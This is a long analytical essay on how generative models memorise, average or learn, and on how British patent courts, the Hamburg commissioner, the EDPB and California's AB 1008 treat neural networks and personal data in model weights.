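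An expert could settle most of a dispute over whether a model has memorised a novel by using the weights, the text of the novel and a second book. The second book should be as similar to the novel as possible and have come out after the model's training data ended. The expert would remove quotations, copyright notices and anything else that circulates separately, then run both books through the model in overlapping fifty-token passages. The memorised passages are those in the novel that score higher than everything in the second book. The expert would also estimate how much of the novel a user could obtain in a realistic number of attempts, and how much of the text the prompt would have to include. Prompt length matters because Llama 3.1 70B yields about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with fifty-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

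Perfect matches aren't always available. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an expert would have to use other recent mysteries and disclose the substitution. Short works are also difficult, because a song's refrain may run to fewer than 37 words. In a case like *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an expert could compensate by asking the model for refrains of songs released after its training.

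*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on "counterfactual memorisation", which is in principle a more direct measure. It compares a model's error on a text when the training data includes that text with its error when the text is left out. This isolates the effect of the one work, but it requires training the model more than once, which for a large commercial model would cost far more than most lawsuits are worth.

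None of these tests can prove that a work is absent, because a better method may later find it. When a model's weights are secret, only the developer can run the full comparison, so an author would need a court to order it.

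## Whether models average, parrot or learn as people do

Extraction tests recover little or nothing of most works, so reciting is only a small part of what models do. People usually describe the rest by saying that a model averages its training data, parrots it, or learns from it as a person would. Researchers can check parts of each claim.

### What an image model averages

For image generators, "average" is literally correct at one point in the process. A generator's training task, predicting the noise in a picture, amounts to estimating the clean original, because subtracting the noise leaves the picture. The training program scores each estimate by its squared error. A noisy picture could have come from many originals, and the estimate with the lowest expected error is the mean of those originals, each weighted by its probability. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls this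 mean the optimal denoiser. If the training pictures are the only possible originals, the formula is short:

best estimate = *w*₁ × picture 1 + *w*₂ × picture 2 + … + *w*ₙ × picture *n*

Each weight *w* is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the noisy picture and that training picture, and σ is the strength of the noise. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the training set consists of one black pixel (−1) and one white pixel (+1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.2, slightly lighter than mid-grey. With strong noise (σ = 2), black gets a weight of 0.475 and white 0.525, so the best estimate is 0.05, almost exactly grey. With weak noise (σ = 0.3), white gets a weight of 0.988 and the estimate is 0.98, almost pure white. A generator starts with strong noise and gradually reduces it, so its early estimates are blurry and its later ones are sharp.

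In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) show that this process ends in an exact copy of a single training picture. As the emerging picture gets closer to one training picture, that picture receives more weight, and the next step pulls more strongly towards it. A model that did this averaging perfectly would therefore produce only copies, so "it only averages" is a poor argument that a model doesn't copy.

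### Where new pictures come from

Real generators mostly produce new pictures, so they must fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli traced the shortfall to two limits in convolutional networks, a common design for image models. Each pixel's estimate depends only on a small patch of neighbouring pixels, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies in the picture. The best estimate under both limits is still a weighted average, but of patches from anywhere in any training picture. Distant parts of a new picture can therefore converge to patches from different sources, producing what Kamb and Ganguli call a patch mosaic.

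The training set in the simplest example is one all-black picture and one all-white picture. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two. A denoiser limited to three-by-three-pixel patches can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, in which each pixel matches the majority colour of its patch.

The theory also predicts the pictures that trained networks make. Given the same starting noise, its pictures accounted for about 94% to 96% of the variation in the networks' pictures, for the best version on each of four sets of small images. It also explains why networks can produce trousers with three legs. In the last stages each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so one side of the picture develops a leg without information about the other side. The fit drops to about 77% for a network with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence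 one another. Modern commercial generators generally use attention, so the theory describes only part of their behaviour.

Small convolutional networks that generate images as patch mosaics resemble the "collage tool" described in the artists' complaint against Stability AI. But the final patches are a few pixels wide, far too small for any artist to own.

Later researchers dispute how much these two limits explain. For *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of celebrities. The standard version produced new and fairly realistic faces. Adding one pooling layer, which widens the area that each pixel depends on, made the network mostly reproduce training photographs, and removing one made it produce distorted faces. Other small changes altered the pictures greatly without changing that area.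 Levine and Weiss conclude that a network produces good new pictures only if its design happens to suit the kind of picture it trains on.

Whether a model copies its training pictures also depends on how long it is trained. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The networks produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the set's size. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph. At that rate, a model trained on a million pictures would begin copying after about 300 million steps. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think this largely explains why big image models rarely copy, although it explains little about pictures that appear in the data hundreds of times. They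 also found that standard measures of picture quality barely differed between training pictures and unseen ones, even after a model had begun to copy, so an expert can't use a good quality score to show whether a model copies.

Researchers describe the same finding in opposite ways. Kamb and Ganguli write that any originality must come from the models' failure to reach their training objective. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, write that creativity "is not a failure to learn the data". Both mean that a network's design keeps it from reaching the optimum, where it would only copy its training data. Bechara and colleagues extended the theory to pictures built from a few discrete values, which are a little more like text. Their formula picked the same value as the trained network 92% of the time with eight possible values and small patches,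 and 82% with larger patches. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the extension is still far from ordinary text.

### Whose work is in the average

If a generated picture draws on thousands of others, removing one of them from the training data may not change it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this with image models made of many smaller components, each trained on a different part of the data. To see what a model would have produced without a given artist's work, they switched off every component trained on it and ran the rest from the same starting noise. They tested 24 models, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 pictures.

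The larger the training set, the less any single removal changed the output. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, one output most resembled a fifteenth-century painting, *Man in Prayer*, and removing the works of Robert Campin, one of its two possible painters, changed the output considerably. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, one output most resembled a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works barely changed the output. Similarly, the earlier *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two networks trained on large sets with no pictures in common compute almost the same function.

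Dai and Gifford's suggestion that this could refute "access", which copyright plaintiffs in the United States use to help prove copying, is weak because access concerns whether the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work, and a developer with the picture in its training set plainly did. Removing artists one at a time also doesn't measure what they contribute together. In most elections, removing any one vote wouldn't change the result, but the result still comes from the votes. Dai and Gifford accept that removing large groups of pictures can have traceable effects, and that commercial models still produce near-identical copies about once in a million outputs. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), whether the result holds for language models is an open question. In the same article, James Grimmelmann, the law professor who co-wrote *The Files Are in the Computer*, expects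 courts to need other ways of assessing copying.

### What a language model does instead

Training pools many writers' word choices into one set of probabilities, and a language model outputs a choice from that set rather than an average of words. Its training error is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token comes next in the data. Suppose that 55% of the relevant sentences call Manchester United the city's best football club and 45% say Manchester City. The ideal model would give the two clubs probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Sampling would return one club or the other, while greedy decoding, which picks the most likely option, would always return United. Further training, for example to make a chatbot helpful, moves the probabilities away from the original frequencies.

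The word "averaging" fits better when used loosely, since something like it can happen across a body of work even when no single text is an average. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers take story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those stories as more creative, but they were also more alike than stories people wrote unaided.

"Averaging" exactly describes the ideal output of an image model at a single step of noise removal, but it is wrong for the finished picture and for anything a language model writes.

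### A parrot hypothesis that can fail

The 2021 description of language models as systems that combine words "without any reference to meaning" is hard to test, because people disagree about what observable behavior would show such reference. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a narrower claim, the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that everything a model does results from surface regularities, namely which tokens follow which, which tend to occur together, and simple patterns of grammar. If this is true, a model told to produce something that those regularities make very unlikely should fall back on the familiar pattern.

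The team wrote instructions for invented languages with many features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and gave the models no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which lets the model write out its reasoning before answering. Each model answered 50 times per rule.

One set of prompts used letter pairs that hardly ever occur in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed the rare pairs. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If the pairs appeared in the output merely because they were in the prompt, the second and third prompts should give similar results. The table shows, for the median run, the share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list, after the researchers removed surrounding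 commentary.

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Unlike the other models, Llama used hardly any rare pairs even when the prompt asked for the new language, and its results for that prompt did not differ reliably from those for the second prompt.

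In a second set of prompts, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instruction also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose verbs further in meaning from the main verbs.

Translation between two invented languages was the hardest test. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending gave the wrong tense. In another, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, and about 17 rules applied at once. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the median on this task was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

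Echoing does not easily explain an exact match, and searches of eight large training collections found no relevant examples to copy. The evidence is weakest for Llama, the only one of the five models without further training to follow instructions, which makes it the closest to the systems that the 2021 paper described. Llama beat random strings on the easier translation task, but the results refute the strong hypothesis more clearly for instruction-trained models than for plain text predictors. All five models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of current limits. Zimmerman and colleagues add that scores fell as the answers moved away from familiar characters and spacing, which suggests that surface patterns still constrain what the models produce.

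### Evidence from inside the networks

Earlier research examined whether language models internally represent what their text describes. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games of Othello, written only as lists of moves. The model received no board and no rules, but nearly all the moves it proposed were legal. A second, simpler network could work out the contents of each square from the first model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing an input. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the model proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built something that worked like a board.

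Such internal models can be poor. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a model trained on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy to about 67%.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced computation inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer became Sacramento. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated candidate rhymes such as "rabbit", then wrote the line to end with one of them. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.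 These cases show that a model can work through intermediate steps, but not how often it does.

### Proofs that nobody had written

A model can't have copied a proof that did not exist, and on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up products of entries, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which allows a shortcut. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent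 takes at least about exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's gives a bound of exp(*c* (log *n*)^(5/4)).

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The Chinese news report 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, says that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. It quotes Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

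The next day OpenAI published a result that is even harder to attribute to repetition. The work of multiplying two large tables of numbers of size *n* grows roughly as *n* to some power, and OpenAI proved that the power is exactly 9/4. According to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, many colleagues had been extremely confident over the decades that it was 2, which is the answer a system repeating the prevailing view would have given.

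Aaronson had announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He meant the title as a joke, but many readers thought he was belittling the models, so he added a note. The Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

### What defenders of the parrot view can reply

One reply is that models' new proofs recombine old methods. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by the quantum computing researcher Yuen, gives this some support. Yuen had partly solved a problem in his field in 2016, and an OpenAI proof started where his paper stopped. It went further with techniques that he thinks specialists in neighbouring areas "probably" knew between them. But human mathematicians also work largely by combining known techniques, which requires seeing which ones fit, so calling this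 kind of recombination parroting would not describe a limitation.

A second reply is that the checker deserves the credit, because the model produces millions of symbols and Lean discards the nonsense. But Lean can only check the proofs the model supplies. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the model would produce the whole proof about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Many valid proofs exist, which improves the odds, but the model's proposals must still be far better than chance for a checker to be useful.

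The best reply is that formal mathematics is itself a matter of form, since Lean checks whether symbols follow rules, and no symbol in the proof has to refer to a physical object such as a bear or a stick. A model could therefore excel at proofs without connecting words to the world. Kempt and Lavie report a related argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who hold that people reason from causal theories about the world, while a system that works from data alone has no such theories. Kempt and Lavie answer that models which correct their own mistakes may be capable of more than this argument allows. They also report a mathematical argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that recreating human-level cognition by computation is intractable. That argument concerns human cognition as a whole, so success on particular problems doesn't contradict it.

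Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who devised the octopus example, accepted in 2020 that a system could learn meaning if its training data linked words to something other than words. Developers now train models with rewards for answers that a program can check, and these rewards are arguably such a link. Defenders can therefore say that the original claim was about systems trained only on text and still holds for them.

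The strong claim that models are parrots is wrong. A weaker version is true: fluent text is no evidence that a model understands the world, and the model is not accountable for what it produces. "Parrot" also fits the passages a model has memorised, though these are a small part of its output.

### How the training procedure compares with a brain's

A network adjusts its weights with an algorithm called backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through every layer along the same connections that produced the answer. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected in 1989 to the idea that brains learn this way, because neurons pass signals in one direction and nobody had found the precise return path the method needs. Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues replied in 2020 that the brain's many feedback connections could carry a rough version of the error signal.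 Nobody has shown that they do, so it is still a hypothesis that brains and networks adjust their connections in a similar way.

A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun replied to such comparisons in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times more raw data through the eyes than the largest language models had in text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to talk.

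The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train models on 100 million words or fewer. In 2023, its first year, the winning models scored higher on the competition's tests, which focus on grammar and language understanding, than some models trained on trillions of words. A model may therefore need far fewer than 11 trillion words to learn grammar. The rest of the data probably matters more for facts and skills, which a child gets partly from other sources.

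People can also learn from a single example. In a 1978 study, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a teacher ask nursery children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", and a week later some of them still knew something about the new word. Language models learn less flexibly. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The training data probably mentioned most of these facts in one direction only. A person who learns such a fact can normally use it in both directions, although people also struggle to recite the alphabet backwards.

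### Learning after training, and recall

A person's brain changes with every conversation, while a model's weights stay fixed after its developer stops training. A model can use new information in its prompt, as in the experiments with invented languages, but it loses that information when the conversation ends unless the product saves notes and adds them to a later prompt. Further training can store new information in the weights, but it may also damage older abilities, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s.

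People and models differ in how well they can recall exact wording, which matters to copyright. Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 that people quickly forget the wording of what they hear but remember the meaning. After about 80 syllables, her listeners could still tell when a sentence's meaning had changed, but mostly missed changes in wording. The Copyright Office's phrase "imperfect impressions" fits this finding. It also fits what models retain of most texts, but not of the few they can recite at book length. Repetition helps both people and models memorise, and many people know prayers and songs by heart, but few could recite a 300-page novel, and none could do so as a by-product of learning to write.

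### Brain recordings and children's experiments

Other studies compare the finished systems. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models against recordings of brain activity in people who were reading or listening to language. They fitted a simple formula to predict the recordings from a model's internal activity, then tested it on other sentences. In some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise, and models that were better at next-word prediction tended to match the brain better. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues later found a close match after only 100 million words of training, which partly answers the objection about data.

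Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three of these recording datasets in 2024. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike, and earlier studies had often split them between the fitting and testing data. With that split, a feature based only on closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. Sentence length and word position explained the match for untrained networks, whose scores had been surprisingly high. On one dataset, these features and fixed representations of word meaning also explained most of the trained models' match.

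A better match would not settle the question either. It would show that two systems represent sentences in similar ways, but they might have come to do so quite differently, just as one student can work out an answer that another looks up.

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compared models with children in 2023. In a passage that GenLaw quotes, they write that children do more than imitate, because they "extract novel and abstract structures from the environment beyond statistical patterns". In one task, participants had to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with a compass, or a teapot, with a round base to trace. Most children and adults chose the teapot, while the models of the time did worse. Yiu and colleagues see language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have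 already found out.

The proofs of 2026 are hard to fit into that account, because nobody had found them before. The paper's title allowed for this with the word "(Yet)". Its point about how children learn has held up better. A child tests an idea by acting on the world, such as by dropping a cup or pulling a cat's tail, and remembers what happened. Models now get a version of this from programs that run their code or check their proofs, but mostly during training, and only where a program can judge the result.

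The claim that a model learns as a person does is wrong about how the model acquires its abilities. A model does learn general rules from examples, but so does a spam filter, so this alone does not make its learning humanlike.

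## How patent and data protection bodies have described neural networks

In patent and data protection law, how to describe a neural network has sometimes been the legal question itself, whereas in most copyright cases it is one step towards deciding whether somebody copied a work. British judges had to decide whether a neural network is a computer program, and privacy regulators and legislators had to decide whether a language model contains personal data.

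### A network that recommends music

Emotional Perception AI applied for a British patent on a system that recommends files, such as music tracks. Websites that suggest music usually stay within a genre, but the company wanted to suggest tracks that produce a similar feeling, whatever their genre.

Its method uses two networks. The first turns people's written descriptions of two tracks into points in a mathematical space, where similar descriptions lie close together. The second places the same tracks in its own space using only properties that a machine can measure, such as tone, speed and loudness. For example, the first network might put a folk ballad and an electronic piece close together because listeners call both "wistful", while the second puts them far apart. Training then adjusts the second network's weights until its distances resemble the first network's. After many such pairs,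 the second network can place a track that nobody has described, and the system sends the user one of that track's neighbours.

Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office, refused the application in June 2022 under the rule against patents on computer programs "as such". He reasoned that people had defined the problem and the training method, and that the network worked only within those limits. He also thought that a better recommendation gave the listener a subjective rather than technical benefit.

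### From "not a program" to "always a program"

Sir Anthony Mann heard the company's appeal in the High Court, in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). He explained that neither side had clearly answered two basic questions, "where is the computer and where is the program?", so he asked for further written submissions. The answers were complicated because engineers can build a neural network in hardware, with electronic components as the neurons, or in software that simulates the neurons on an ordinary computer. Both give the same results, but the hardware version is faster.

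The Patent Office conceded that a hardware network runs no program to which the exclusion applies. Mann did not rule on whether this was correct, but suggested that the Office probably conceded it because the network follows what it has learned for itself, not instructions laid down by a person. He then held that a simulated network works at a different level, "albeit metaphorically", from the software underneath it, and that it is not a program either because it does the same thing as the hardware version. Both sides accepted that the training stage involved a program, but Mann held that the company was not claiming that program. Eight days after his ruling, the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023) announced an immediate change in how its examiners treated such applications.

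Mann's reasoning depended heavily on the concession, which the Office withdrew on appeal. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for the Office in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited* (2024). Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as a machine that processes information and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". Under these definitions the network, whether hardware or simulated, is the computer, and its weights are the program. Changing the weights changes how the same machine processes information, so an engineer can give an untrained network a new ability just by copying in the weights of a trained one with the same design.

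The company argued that a program consists of logical steps written by a person who understands the problem, whereas a network's developers often can't say how it reaches its answers. Birss replied that people don't write the machine code that ordinary computers run either, because another program produces it from the code they write. He held that "[h]ow the program came into being is irrelevant." It also didn't matter to him that the weights of a finished network may never change, since the chip in a washing machine has a fixed program too. This removed the support for Mann's view, because a network that had learned everything for itself could still be a program.

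On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), also held that a neural network is a program, but it defined the program differently. According to the Court's summary, Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt adopted Thorpe's description of a network as an abstract model that takes in numbers, applies a series of mathematical operations and outputs numbers. The same network can run on many kinds of machine, so it can't itself be a machine. IPPT's headnotes, *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026), explain that the program is the whole arrangement of neurons, with their links, weights and activation functions, and the computer is whatever machine runs it, even if a manufacturer builds the finished weights permanently into a circuit. According to Skelton's *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents,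 Design and Trademarks* (2026), the judges also found Birss's definition of a computer too broad.

The Supreme Court's account is more convincing than Birss's, because a list of weights doesn't instruct a machine to do anything until someone specifies which neurons the weights connect and what each neuron does with the sum of its weighted inputs.

The three courts had essentially the same account of how the network worked, but they focused on different levels of it. Mann focused on the network's behaviour and how the network had acquired it, Birss on the numbers, and the Supreme Court on the function that the numbers and the design together compute. The Supreme Court's summary introduces a neural network as a model "inspired by the human brain", but the Court's reasoning does not depend on the resemblance.

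### Why the company won anyway

Emotional Perception lost the argument about programs but won its appeal because the Supreme Court also changed the test. For 20 years, British courts had followed guidance from the *Aerotel* case. They identified what an invention added to existing knowledge and asked whether that contribution was technical, ignoring anything on the excluded list. Birss had applied this test and agreed with Thorpe. He held that a song is worth recommending because of its aesthetic qualities, which are not technical, even if a machine finds the song by measuring sound.

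The Supreme Court replaced *Aerotel* with the European Patent Office's approach, which a senior board there had endorsed in 2021. An application now passes the first stage if the invention uses any physical hardware, however ordinary. The judges called this a "very low hurdle". The company's system passed because a neural network has to run on hardware. It would also have passed if the judges had held that a network was not a program, so the description made no difference to the result at this stage.

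In the next, harder stages, an examiner must set aside features that don't contribute to the invention's technical character, then ask whether what remains is new and not obvious. No British court had applied this filter, so the Supreme Court sent the application back to the hearing officer without applying it. Thorpe's objection could return before him. A board of the European Patent Office held, in a case about Yahoo, that whether a song recommendation is good or bad is not a technical effect. If the hearing officer sets aside emotional similarity for the same reason, he may be left with a computer that compares files and sends one to a user, which is hardly new. A network that controlled an X-ray machine would be in a much stronger position. Slaughter and May's *Emotions run high in UK Supreme Court as Aerotel approach rejected* says it is unclear whether the new approach will change which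 inventions get patents.

The ruling also leaves open what information a network contains. A two-line program that prints a woman's name and address is a set of instructions, but it also contains her address.

### Hamburg: no personal data in the model

The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues that language models store no personal data. Its main argument is that individual tokens carry no information about a person. A program splits the name "Mia Müller", for example, into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the weights come to reflect that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make "Mühe", the German for "effort"), and the authority regards this as a fact about the German language. It contrasts tokens with identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP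 addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or their property. Denmark's regulator had reached the same conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate findings.

The token argument holds for a common surname. It fails when the weights make one street and house number likely after one person's full name, because no regularity of German explains that. A model's prediction depends on all the preceding text, not just the last fragment. Ordinary text files can also contain an address, even though they are made of pieces that mean nothing alone.

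The second argument rests on the Court of Justice's case law, under which information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority accepts that people have made some models reproduce training data, but says that this takes expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, and may break German law. To prove memorisation, a researcher does need something to compare the output with, but someone looking for a particular person's address could check the model's answer by going there.

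The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key could restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but data protection law protects each person separately, and the weights can contain Mia Müller's address even if nearly all the other training data is lost.

As a result, the right of erasure doesn't cover the model, only what people type into a system and what the system puts out. Data protection law doesn't apply merely because a company stores a language model on its server, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The authority still advises companies to guard against extraction, though it doubts in a footnote that the extracted records would be personal data.

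*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues against both regulators. Information about a person is still personal when it is on a public website, so a model that has memorised it may itself be personal data.

### The European Data Protection Board: it depends on the model

The EU's national data protection authorities had no common position, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together, for one. The Board responded in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, represented as mathematical objects, and that information can still relate to someone when it is encoded in a form people can't read. That answers Hamburg's token argument. But the Board did not conclude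 that every model trained on personal data contains some.

Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer has adjusted to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. The Board considers a model not designed to provide personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. This must be true for every person whose data was used in training, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

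The test puts the burden on developers, who have to document how they chose and filtered the training data, whether they used techniques that limit the influence of any one record, and how well the model withstood attacks. Resisting known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm a claim of anonymity from the documents, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The result can also depend on access, since a model that anyone can use faces more kinds of attack than one available only to a company's employees.

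If a model isn't anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the weights themselves, and a request for erasure can in principle cover them, though the Board wrote no special rule on erasure. The right to erasure applies only in certain cases, such as when the company processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. Developers often rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training, and the Board stressed that people then have a right to object, which can also lead to erasure.

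The Board also disagreed with Hamburg about the effect of unlawful training. It said that the breach should not affect the use of a model that the developer has since made anonymous. If the model still contains personal data, the Board said the effect depends on the case, and a company that deploys someone else's model should have checked how it was made.

### California: any system that can output the information

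California's Assembly Bill 1008, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, amended the state's consumer privacy law. The June 2024 version of the bill listed the formats in which personal information can exist, including "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as well as compressed and encrypted files.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records a dispute over model weights. A coalition of industry associations wrote that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data. Bauer-Kahan replied that text generators are effectively a form of compression, like .zip files, and cited the Google DeepMind paper *Language Modeling Is Compression*. She suggested that a business could use a language model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer.

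The example doesn't support her point about weights. A business that compressed its customer list in this way would send the buyer a compressed file separate from the model. That file would contain the customers' details, and the bill already covered compressed files. Her better argument was that models can recite parts of their training data.

She agreed to replace "model weights" with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". In a July memo, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) set out the amended list, which also includes paper documents and vinyl records. The trade association CCIA (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, calling the new entry "inaccurate and misleading" and objecting that the bill didn't define AI systems. Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's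 *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

The amendment avoided the dispute about what weights contain by referring to the system's behaviour instead. The new wording is wider in one respect, because it covers a chatbot that looks up a web page and outputs an address that was never in its weights. It also sets no minimum likelihood, so read literally it would cover almost any language model, since a model that samples its words has some tiny chance of producing any address. In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Francis, Do and Gray point to ambiguities in how existing privacy rights would apply to such systems.

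The bill expanded deletion rights less than its wording suggests. California's law lets people ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them, but "publicly available" information doesn't count as personal. Bauer-Kahan's original bill would have removed that exemption for anything a company scraped from websites in bulk, but she agreed to drop that part. Someone whose details a developer took from a public web page may therefore have no right to deletion, even if the model can output them.

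### One address, once in a thousand tries

Suppose Hanna Vogt lives in a city with a million addresses. She finds that a public chatbot with no web access gives her correct address once in a thousand tries when asked where she lives. She asks the chatbot's company to delete her address.

| Text | Is the address in the model personal data? | What she can have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg paper | No, only in a prompt or an answer | Her address in stored prompts and answers |
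| EDPB opinion | Almost certainly yes | In principle the address in the weights, if she meets the GDPR's conditions for erasure |
| AB 1008 | Yes, unless it counts as publicly available | The address, if the company collected it from her |

Hamburg's argument about effort doesn't fit this case. Someone who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing the right address, and someone who asks 10,000 times should see it about ten times. If no other address comes up more than once or twice, hers will stand out. The Hamburg paper mentions an experiment in which 25 million queries cost researchers $200. At that price, 10,000 queries cost eight cents, and repeating a question takes no expertise. The authority would have to rely on its weaker argument about tokens.

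The EDPB's test gives a different answer because it depends on what people can get out of the model. With millions of users and such an easy method, the likelihood of someone obtaining the address is not insignificant. Blocking the address with a filter in the chatbot would reduce the chance of obtaining it through queries, but the Board also considers direct access to the model. If the company lets people download the weights, they can run the model without the filter. If only twenty employees can use the model and the company controls what they ask, a regulator might reach another conclusion.

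Under AB 1008, whether Vogt can have her address deleted depends on where the company got it. If she typed it into the chatbot and the company trained on her conversation, she has a good claim to deletion. If a crawler copied it from her own public website, it probably isn't personal information in California. If criminals stole it from a shop and posted it online, the exemption for public information should not apply, because nobody made the address public lawfully. But the right to delete still probably doesn't help her, because the company didn't collect the address from her.

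A rate of one in a thousand does not by itself prove that the weights hold the address. In a city with a million addresses, a blind guess would be right once in a million tries, so the model does a thousand times better than chance and supplies about half of the 20 or so bits needed to pick out one address. But if Vogt lived in a village of 1,000 houses and the weights held only the name of her village, one in a thousand would be no better than a blind guess. The fair test is to compare how often the model gives her address with how often it gives others in the same village. Hamburg is right that a model's output can match real data by coincidence, but that is a reason to test the particular case, not to rule out stored personal data in every model.

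If she wins, the company still has to remove the address from a finished model. Retraining from scratch would be the surest remedy, but it is far too expensive to do for each request. The company could instead adjust the weights to make the address less likely to appear, but this might leave traces that a better extraction method could recover. It could also filter the output, which leaves the weights unchanged. On Hamburg's view, a filter would give her nearly everything the law offers, but on the EDPB's view it might not be enough, and regulators have discretion over what to order.

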